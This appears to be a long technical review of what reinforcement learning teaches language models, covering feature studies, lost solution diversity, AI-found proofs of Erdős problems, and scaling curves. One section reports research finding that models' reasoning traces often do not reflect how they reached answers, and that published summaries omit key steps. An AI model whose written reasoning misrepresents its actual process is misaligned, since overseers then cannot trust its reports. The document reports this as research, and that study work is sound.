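Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to track internal patterns, called features, through 13 training checkpoints. They trained it on states from all the checkpoints so that a given feature meant the same thing throughout. In their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change occurred in about ten features. The features that strengthened were active on arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps.

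The reward required both a correct answer and the proper format, so the researchers scored the two separately. Adding the strengthened features to the model before training raised its score under the reward's rule from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% reached by short training. When the scoring ignored format, adding the features raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 33.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a format the checker accepted.

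The researchers then asked whether training had made any problems newly solvable. They tested another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They found 29 problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. They sampled the base model 64 times on each of these problems.

| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
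|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 of the newly solved problems, so training had made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. But these were easy problems, on which the base model already succeeded about a quarter of the time. Even if 10% of newly solved problems were beyond the base model, there would be about a 5% chance that a sample of 29 contained none of them. The result is weak evidence about problems on which the base model fails thousands of times.

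Longer training improved the reasoning of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Its progress had seemed to stop only because the training schedule gradually reduced the size of the updates. When Du and colleagues continued for 2,000 steps with updates of a constant size, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% before training to 40.8%. The share of correctly formatted responses rose much more, from 10.8% to 98.3%.

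They also identified a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features had almost no effect. Holding the arithmetic features at a fixed level in the base model raised its accuracy by only about 6 points, while training raised it by about 34. The features stayed active throughout the trained model's response but faded during the base model's. So training apparently taught the model to sustain a computation, which one fixed adjustment couldn't reproduce.

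### How training closes off other solutions

Training that makes a model choose one route more reliably can also make it abandon others. Zhou and Li (2026) studied this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown puzzles, for which a program can list every solution. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 by writing 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The researchers grouped solutions by their first number and operation, which they called the entrance. Both solutions here have the entrance "4 ×".

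They followed two training runs, one using PPO and one using GRPO, and sampled 320 responses to each puzzle.

| Measure | PPO, step 50 → 275 | GRPO, step 25 → 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 5.1% → 28.5% | 12.1% → 42.9% |
| Share of all possible solutions found | 33.7% → 11.1% | 46.7% → 26.8% |
| Completion of a chosen entrance when the researchers supplied it | 11.3% → 21.2% | 13.1% → 18.8% |

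The models became more accurate but found a smaller share of the solutions. They could still complete the others when the researchers supplied an entrance, and later checkpoints were more likely to finish a solution that used it. When the entrance wasn't supplied, the final PPO model produced a solution that used it only 1.8% of the time.

The researchers identified 28 entrances that the PPO model had used at step 50 but did not use in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these entrances, the step-275 model completed them 52.9% of the time, about as often as the step-50 model (47.5%). A trained model can therefore still carry out a strategy that is missing from hundreds of its samples.

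The probabilities of alternative solutions also changed most at the start of the response. Their log-probability fell 16 times as much per token before the first operation as after it in the PPO run, and 11 times as much in the GRPO run. The opening matters more than usual in Countdown because only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation follow it. But on AIME, Zhang and colleagues found that later choices contributed more than the opening.

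The narrowing also affects methods that people would recognise. In one GSM8K problem, Henry meant to bake twice as many cookies as last year, baked 15 too many, dropped 5 and had 110 left. A solver can work backwards (add 5, subtract 15, then halve the result to get 50) or write an equation for last year's number. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After zero-RL, none of 64 responses did, and 53 used the same equation.

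This loss isn't inevitable. Olmo 3's final model, which was trained on worked solutions and on preferences between responses before reinforcement learning, still worked backwards in 6 of 64 responses. In the PPO run, Zhou and Li mixed some of the final model's weights with those from step 50, which raised the share of Countdown solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy. The model's earlier tendencies were still useful, although ordinary training had nearly eliminated them from its responses.

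### Whether a trace shows how the model found its answer

Most of the evidence about strategies comes from reasoning traces, and relying on it means assuming that the methods a model writes down helped it reach the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Causal importance concerns whether the trace affects the model's answer. The researchers cut off a trace after *k* tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave the answer it had originally given. They compared this with p_T, the same probability after the full trace of *T* tokens:

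causal importance = average over all k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are the same and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through the trace, the score is about 0.18. If it is already 0.9 at the start and stays there, the score is 0, so the model could have given the same answer without the trace.

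Sufficiency means that another reader can get the answer from the trace. The researchers deleted any explicit statement of the answer and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. The test is lenient because a trace can pass even if it leaves out some steps.

In one study, Qwen2.5-3B, a model already trained to follow instructions, received reasoning training on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym. Causal importance, which measures how much the written reasoning affects the answer, fell on 19 tasks. By the end of training, it was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Sufficiency, which measures whether a reader can work out the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17. On one task that involved rearranging a matrix, the model became more accurate while its written reasoning turned into vague plans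 with no intermediate matrices. On geometry problems, it wrote out calculations that affected the answer and that another reader could check.

To see whether the model needed the traces, the researchers retrained it to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, answering immediately worked about as well, with accuracy 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason was 18 points more accurate. Outcome rewards had therefore produced traces that the model used when they helped it solve the problem but that did little when it could solve it without them. Counting words or behaviours in a model's traces would miss any strategy it carries out without writing it down.

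These results come mostly from small models on tasks that don't always require written reasoning, so they don't show that traces are just as unnecessary on AIME problems. The swapping experiments suggest that the traces do matter, since changing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the base model's accuracy. But a trace can affect the answer without describing how the model found it, as when "Alright" improved accuracy though it describes no method. A trace can also describe a sensible check that has no effect on the solution, as with the doubt about the rhombus.

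Worked examples can make traces more reliable. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency were both close to zero and had the model imitate 64 traces by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. But these traces show the model how to reason, which limits their use in research on undemonstrated strategies. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both scores, without worked examples and with little effect on accuracy. That reward no longer depended only on the final answer, though it still didn't specify a method.

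## New arguments in mathematical proofs

Mathematicians can check a finished proof without trusting the reasoning trace behind it. If the problem was open, the model had no known solution to copy, and specialists can compare its method with what people had already tried. This makes solved open problems a different kind of evidence from exam scores, since a base model may have read an exam's answers. But the proof of a new theorem can still consist entirely of familiar steps. The method may be a known tool applied in a new place or, more rarely, a new technique that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

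Many of the early AI proofs solved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. These problems vary greatly in difficulty, and many of the AI solutions were less original than they first appeared, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. Two results from spring 2026 have held up better, and mathematicians have written about both in detail.

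### A random chain of divisors

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member *a*, using natural logarithms. In the 1960s, he and two colleagues conjectured that if every member is at least *x*, the highest possible score approaches 1 as *x* grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University proved the best earlier bound, about 1.399.

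In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price, Lichtman, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and five others then developed the idea further. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea in terms of chains.

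In a chain such as 1, 2, 4, 12, each number divides the next, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. Now suppose a random procedure generates the chain. It can visit at most one member of the set, so the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. If the procedure visits every number *n* with a probability of at least 1/(n log n), then

score = sum of 1/(a log a) ≤ sum of the chances of visiting each a ≤ 1

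The remaining step is to find a procedure that visits every number often enough. Much of the earlier research implicitly used a simple procedure that repeatedly divides a number by its largest prime factor, as in 12, 4, 2, 1. Reversing it gives a random chain that grows from 1, but this chain visits some numbers only about 0.56 times as often as the argument requires. This gives a bound of 1/0.56, or about 1.78, which Lichtman had lowered to 1.399 with further arguments.

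The new procedure uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, which equals log p for any power of a prime *p* and 0 for every other number. It divides *n* by a factor *q* with probability Λ(q)/log n. Starting from 12, there are three possibilities:

| Divide 12 by | Probability | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | log 2 / log 12 = 28% | 6 |
| 3 | log 3 / log 12 = 44% | 4 |
| 4 | log 2 / log 12 = 28% | 3 |

The probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12, an instance of a standard identity in number theory. Run in reverse, the procedure visits each large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n), so the bound approaches 1.

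In a post of the same title on his blog, What's new (2026), Tao calls the switch to this procedure the key innovation, although the model did not describe it in quite these terms. Scientific American reports that the formula was well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to apply it to this type of question. Tao told the magazine that everyone who worked on the problem had started with much the same sequence of moves and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman said the model's raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant.

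On Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, part of a website that collects Erdős's problems, mathematicians discussed what wrong turn earlier work had taken. One contributor thought it was translating the problem into continuous mathematics, but another objected that the arguments by Erdős and Lichtman were not continuous. Contributors agreed more with a later description, that earlier proofs had mainly tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, whereas the new one used all of its prime factors.

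GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have reliably carried an established method from combinatorics over to number theory, although the details varied from run to run. Arb Research ran the model on the problem ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. Eight runs produced a claimed proof, each after 38 to 67 minutes. If all eight proofs are correct, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. In almost all of the runs, the model used a random chain, which it often called the Lubell method, after a 1966 argument about collections of sets in which no set contains another. It did not highlight the von Mangoldt procedure in any run, and in two runs it built the chain in a different way.

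Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966, whose first proof also came from a model working alone, and a revised form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin. They also found a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman had proved in 2022. People contributed more to that proof, including the idea of using a downward chain. The researchers say mathematicians seem to have overlooked this new method since 1935. Its ingredients were old, but it can fairly be called new because it solves several problems that earlier techniques had failed to solve. Tao told Scientific American that its long-term significance was still unclear.

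### Many points at the same distance

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using longer distances within the grid. Each point away from the edges has 12 others exactly 5 units away, such as the point 3 units across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1 and gives about 6n pairs.

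Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions, and the number of pairs grows as *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*), where C is a constant. The part of the exponent above 1 shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement of points.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, for some fixed δ > 0. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians (2026), presents a simplified proof and each mathematician's reflections.

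The construction treats a grid point (a, b), with *a* and *b* whole, as the Gaussian integer a + bi, where *i* is the square root of −1. The way Gaussian integers factor explains why some distances occur in so many directions. The model replaced them with the integers of richer number systems called number fields. These integers form a grid in many dimensions, and the proof flattens that grid onto the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* compares the result to a shadow. OpenAI's Mehtaab Sawhney told the magazine that it was too difficult to draw, even with only a few points.

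The important choice was what to hold fixed and what to let grow:

| Construction | Number system | Size limit on the points | Pairs at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | Gaussian integers | Grows | n^(1 + C/log log n) |
| The most natural generalisation | Another fixed number field | Grows | Same rate of growth |
| The model's construction | Fields of increasing degree | Stays fixed | n^(1 + δ) |

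Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains that the solution was probably harder to find because replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed system gives the same growth Erdős got. Someone who tried this would have no reason to think that a sequence of systems could do better.

The model instead increased the degree of the field, which determines the number of dimensions. The numbers of points and pairs then both grow exponentially with the dimension. For instance, if there were 100^d points and 110^d pairs in dimension *d*, the number of pairs would be about n^1.02 for every *d*, where n is the number of points.

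The proof needs an infinite sequence of number fields. Their discriminants, which measure how thinly the grid is spread, must not grow too fast, and certain primes must split into as many factors as possible in every field. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed the theory that supplies such fields. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had since proved a stronger result than the model needed.

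The simplified proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's follow-up, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), raised this to 0.014. Even then, n^0.014 reaches 2 only at about 3 × 10²¹ points, but any fixed exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture.

Specialists agree that most of the tools were familiar. Researchers had already used similar sequences of number fields to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high dimensions. Alon and colleagues call letting the degree grow without limit a novel ingredient of the argument. A June 2026 assessment, *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, concluded instead that the model cleverly combined existing ideas but "didn’t pioneer any genuinely new techniques". So the model proved a new theorem by applying a known tool to a new problem. The case for a new technique is weaker here than for the primitive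 sets, although *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which refutes another well-known conjecture, cites the paper by Alon and colleagues and appeared the same month.

Experts also describe the model's departure from Erdős differently. Mark Sellke of OpenAI told Scientific American that the construction was "totally different" from the square grid, whereas Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, calls it a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation. These descriptions are compatible because the points look nothing like a grid, even though the method for finding them extends Erdős's.

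### Why people had missed the counterexample

Daniel Litt, another of the nine, called the solution clever and natural, and said it was the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself. He suggested that such problems can stay open because the people working on them are mistaken about the answer, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. Both explanations fit here, since most people believed the conjecture and few specialists in the geometry of point sets know the theory behind these number fields.

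Jacob Tsimerman had come close when he briefly looked for a counterexample using varying number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found the prospect "very scary" because there were many ways to set up the construction and such attempts often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but that without the proof they would have had no particular reason to look. Tsimerman's failure is weak evidence against her claim that they could have found it, since he worked on the problem only briefly and without the others.

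Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposed a way to measure the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. Roughly, the difficulty is

2^k + t

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then needs to complete the proof. The first term is the cost of trying every possible set of hints of that length, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a billion for 30.

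For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This is only one bit of information, but Gowers would count it as more because so few people expected the conjecture to be false. The second hint would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture about distances would have needed quite a bit more help.

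This explains his mixed reaction. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He expected a proof to require a major new idea, while a model could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

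Gowers's measure resembles what researchers estimate when they sample a base model, which is how unlikely the right sequence of choices is. A model that can explore many routes for hours may find a short sequence even if each step is familiar, as in the experiments on composition. That may describe these models' current strengths but not a lasting limit. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the model's published reasoning that it explored possible hints less efficiently than people do, and he bet that progress would not level off soon.

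### Methods in the later proofs

AI systems have solved many more open problems since June, so that month's verdict on the unit distance proof is not enough to judge what models do now. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and concerns networks of points joined by lines. It states that in any network where no single line is the only link between two parts, one can choose loops that together cover every line exactly twice. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and combined methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on it, leaving easy solutions for models to find.

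The methods of the October results are harder to classify. One of OpenAI's proofs that month ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that would have disrupted the expected pattern of the primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how mathematicians then competed to simplify the proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford talked with OpenAI's Astra model and found a version that Tao called "particularly elegant". Green said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI to shorten a later version to three pages using more elementary classical tools.

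The proof needed only classical tools, but it may have combined them in a new way. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said that he and others had spent decades trying to prove the result, so the combination was at least hard for people to find.

Praise for a result can also reflect its importance rather than its method. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one proof in the October release would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", as reported in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Mathematicians can award that medal for applying known tools brilliantly as well as for inventing new ones.

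Even more recent results are OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture in October, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis in November, and Anthropic's solution of the invariant subspace problem in December. Specialists would have to compare each result with earlier attempts on the same problem, as they did for primitive sets and unit distances, to judge whether it introduced a new technique.

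### Dividing the credit

Even a clear verdict on a proof does not show how the model came to write it. The idea could come mainly from pretraining text, reasoning training, or long computation at answer time, all of which build on people's earlier work. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about how it trained these models for outsiders to separate these causes. The company says that the unit distance model was a general-purpose system not trained specifically for mathematics, but general reasoning training can include any number of mathematics problems.

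OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation at answer time. This can show how much the extra computation helped a fully trained model, but not how much each stage of training contributed. Running the same test on the base model and on checkpoints from reasoning training would show that. Similarly, the ten repeat runs on primitive sets show that the finished model could often find the approach, but not whether its base model could.

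People also contributed by choosing the problem, running the model and checking its output. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, notes that OpenAI's paper on unit distances lists no human authors, although one researcher ran the model and two others verified the proof. For the cycle double cover conjecture, OpenAI prompted the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. With a different prompt, the same model might have dismissed the problem because it was unsolved.

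The published reasoning does little to settle the matter. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary, *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, instead of the original text. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, observed that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample and moved quickly through many ideas until it reached the crucial one. For the primitive sets problem, the published summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, even though the proof depends on it. A contributor to the discussion on Bloom's page asked where the idea came from and why the model kept it after abandoning so many others, but the summary explains neither.

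Published successes also don't show how often the models fail. Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. Wood points out that the unit distance proof gives no information about the many times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The repeat runs by Arb Research are valuable partly because they include the failures, but they cover only one problem, which the model was already known to have solved.

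Missing citations make it even harder to judge what was new. Wood found that the model's paper on unit distances did not properly reference closely related earlier ideas. Mathematicians normally assume that a human author who leaves out such work didn't know about it and had the ideas independently, but they can't assume this of a model that is in some sense familiar with all of the literature. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks, based on the model's reasoning, that it probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

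The same problem arose with OpenAI's October proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Without those references, a reader can easily mistake a step the model recalled for one it invented. OpenAI could search its training data for the earlier papers, but finding them would not show whether the model had learned the step from them or worked it out itself.

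## Why new strategies are hard to see coming on scaling curves

OpenAI did not know in advance when its models would start to solve famous open problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company had tracked how well its base models predicted text, but that it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. Models get better at predicting text fairly smoothly as developers use more computation, but new strategies can appear abruptly.

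### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law relates the computation used in pretraining to the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. The usual form is

L(C) = L_min + a / C^b

where *C* is the amount of computation and L_min is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what people write. Researchers estimate L_min, *a* and *b* from small models and use them to predict the loss of a larger one. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

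On OpenAI's main test data, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the loss is in natural-log units, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. OpenAI associates these modest changes with fluent conversation, productive chain-of-thought reasoning, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the mathematical breakthroughs began after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

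The loss is a poor guide to particular abilities because it averages over all kinds of text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and the model learns to give that token a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The average loss falls by log(90)/100,000, or about 0.000045, which is too small to see on a graph. Two models with the same loss could also solve a problem by different methods.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reasoning training. Mint's *Explained* reports that one of OpenAI's own caveats is that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training.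 The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and the test dataset is small. If it is approximately right, though, the loss curve was nearly flat during the years when the use of reasoning training grew quickly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers debated sudden abilities before reasoning training became common. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extending the performance curve of smaller models is not enough alone to predict it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples that include multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

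In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can hide steady progress towards one. For example, suppose a problem takes six steps, the model has to get every step right, and its mistakes are independent:

| Reliability per step | All 6 steps correct | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
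| 50% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 26% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 53% | 12% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% |

If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 90%, its score on six-step problems rises from 1.6% to 53%. A researcher who counted correct steps would have seen the improvement coming. On 20-step problems, the model would seem to have no ability until its steps were quite reliable.

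This explanation assumes that the method stays the same. A model that learns to merge the six steps into three, each still 80% reliable, raises its success rate from 26% to 51%. Measuring the original steps more finely would not have predicted the change, because the model no longer takes them.

Scoring does not explain every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper then redefined an emergent ability as one that models with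 a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack. This definition helps identify when a known ability appeared, but not predict which abilities will appear at the next threshold.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training). The models' results fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps might be genuine, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

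### How a reward delays and then speeds up learning

All-or-nothing scoring matters more in reasoning training than in evaluating a finished model, where changing the scoring method changes only the graph. In reasoning training, the score is also the reward, so changing it affects what the model learns.

A model has to sample a strategy before training can reward it, and each reward makes the strategy more likely to appear again. Let *p* be the chance that a rollout uses the strategy successfully. In a simple model of this process, *p* grows in proportion to itself and slows down as it approaches 1:

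dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p)

Under this rule, the odds p/(1 − p) double at regular intervals. Suppose *p* starts at 1 in 10,000 and the odds double every 50 training steps:

| Training step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rollouts | 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 29% | 87% | 99% |

The success rate grows by a factor of about 16 between steps 0 and 200, and again between steps 200 and 400. On an ordinary graph from 0% to 100%, though, the first 400 steps look almost flat and the next 400 look like a breakthrough. Plotting the logarithm of the odds would give a straight line.

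Real training is probably more abrupt than this. If a model makes a single yes-or-no choice, plain gradient training on the reward makes *p* grow at a rate proportional to p² at first. One factor of *p* arises because the model rarely samples the strategy, and the other because a given change in the network barely moves a very small probability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowers the exponent to about 1.5, which still means a longer flat stretch and a steeper rise.

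The formula also assumes that successes come regularly. With 512 rollouts per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, a strategy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per rollout succeeds about once every 20 steps. At 1 in a million, the first success takes about 1,950 steps on average, with a 5% chance of coming within 100 steps and a 5% chance of taking more than 5,800. Two otherwise identical runs could therefore improve at very different times.

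### Experiments with delayed jumps

The best-known example in a language model is the robot-sorting puzzle that Sun and colleagues used, where the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the partial-credit warm-up and then jumped. Each step had 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.5% would still have meant about four correct programs per step. The success rate can grow many times over while staying below 1%, where the growth is hard to see on the curve.

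The simple model can't fully account for this jump. Going from 0.01% to 1% takes about 7 doublings, but going from 1% to 99% takes 13, so the visible rise should last longer than the hidden growth before it. The rise is probably faster because the puzzles share a solution. Once the model can write a program that detects one pattern of coloured tape, it can adapt the program to the others, and a few successes improve its performance on the whole family.

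The same team saw delayed jumps with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, another family of puzzles, and programs that simulate bouncing balls. The bouncing-ball run needed no partial credit, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. But the success rate on a harder family of robot puzzles stayed at zero even with partial credit, and one successful run collapsed when training continued.

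Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking. The word originally described a different pattern, in which a model quickly fits its training examples but gets new ones right only much later (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In the puzzle experiment, performance was flat before the jump even on the training problems, so the two curves have a similar shape but may have different causes.

The 2026 theory paper *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* connects these delays to the six-step example. In its simplified model, success on a problem with *L* steps depends on Δ^L, where Δ is roughly how much more likely the correct next step is than an unrelated one. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to

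Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

This signal is about 25,000 times stronger at Δ = 0.9 than at Δ = 0.5 for a 20-step problem, but only 7 times stronger for a 6-step problem. Training on shorter problems can therefore improve the model's individual steps until longer problems begin to provide a signal. If the gap in length is too large, the model nearly masters the short problems before the long ones become learnable. Progress then stalls because the signal from the short problems fades as Δ approaches 1.

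The researchers tested this on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when they trained it only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but it stayed at zero for 1,000 steps when they trained it only on five-digit numbers. For mixed training, they compared closely spaced lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, with widely spaced ones, such as three, six and nine. With close spacing, the model improved on longer multiplications one length after another. With wide spacing, it plateaued for a long time before improving on the second length, and it never improved on the longest. The curve looked smooth or sudden depending on which problems the researchers had included.

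The choice of easier problems can also determine which strategy the model learns. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a small Qwen model to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten points each. The model's score stayed at zero under four reinforcement learning methods, including three that add denser rewards or encourage varied attempts. Ordinary outcome rewards worked once the researchers mixed in an equal number of problems with five branches of five points. Problems with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Problems with very short branches didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a connection, without backtracking.

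Near the limit of what a model can learn, whether a run improves depends on luck. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on text games in which a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle. A key opens a chest, but it sometimes jams, and occasionally the lock has changed and only a second tool will work. After two failures, the second tool is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player making that switch. They then ran reinforcement learning 210 times and checked nine pairs of tools and obstacles. The model learned to switch for none of the pairs in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in the other 19.

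The best predictor of whether a run took off was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. A run had a 10% chance of taking off with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80. The number of attempts alone was a poor predictor. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs took off when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256. The larger groups covered only 400 problems, so if 5% of the locks had changed, only about 20 groups could have contained a winning switch.

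Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also tried four and eight times as much training at a level of rarity where no run had learned the switch, and 15 of 20 runs then learned it. The figure of 35 is specific to these games and to models with at most 85 million parameters, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar borderline in a text maze. GRPO failed when the starting model rarely succeeded and worked when the model often succeeded. The result depended on the random seed when the model's success rate was in between.

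A curve that flattens may also stay flat. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent rewarded only for correct final answers. Its performance rose, levelled off around step 2,000, and stayed below that of a smaller published agent.

### Telling the causes apart

A sudden rise can come from all-or-nothing scoring, a long wait for the first successes, or a change in the training setup or data. Each would leave different evidence:

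| Possible cause | What to measure | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Partial success at saved checkpoints, such as correct steps or tests passed | The new curve rises smoothly through the jump |
| Rare first success | Several runs with different seeds, counting rewarded rollouts that use the strategy | The jump comes at different times and follows a build-up of these rollouts |
| Change in setup or data | Two runs from the same earlier checkpoint, one with the change and one without | Only the run with the change jumps |

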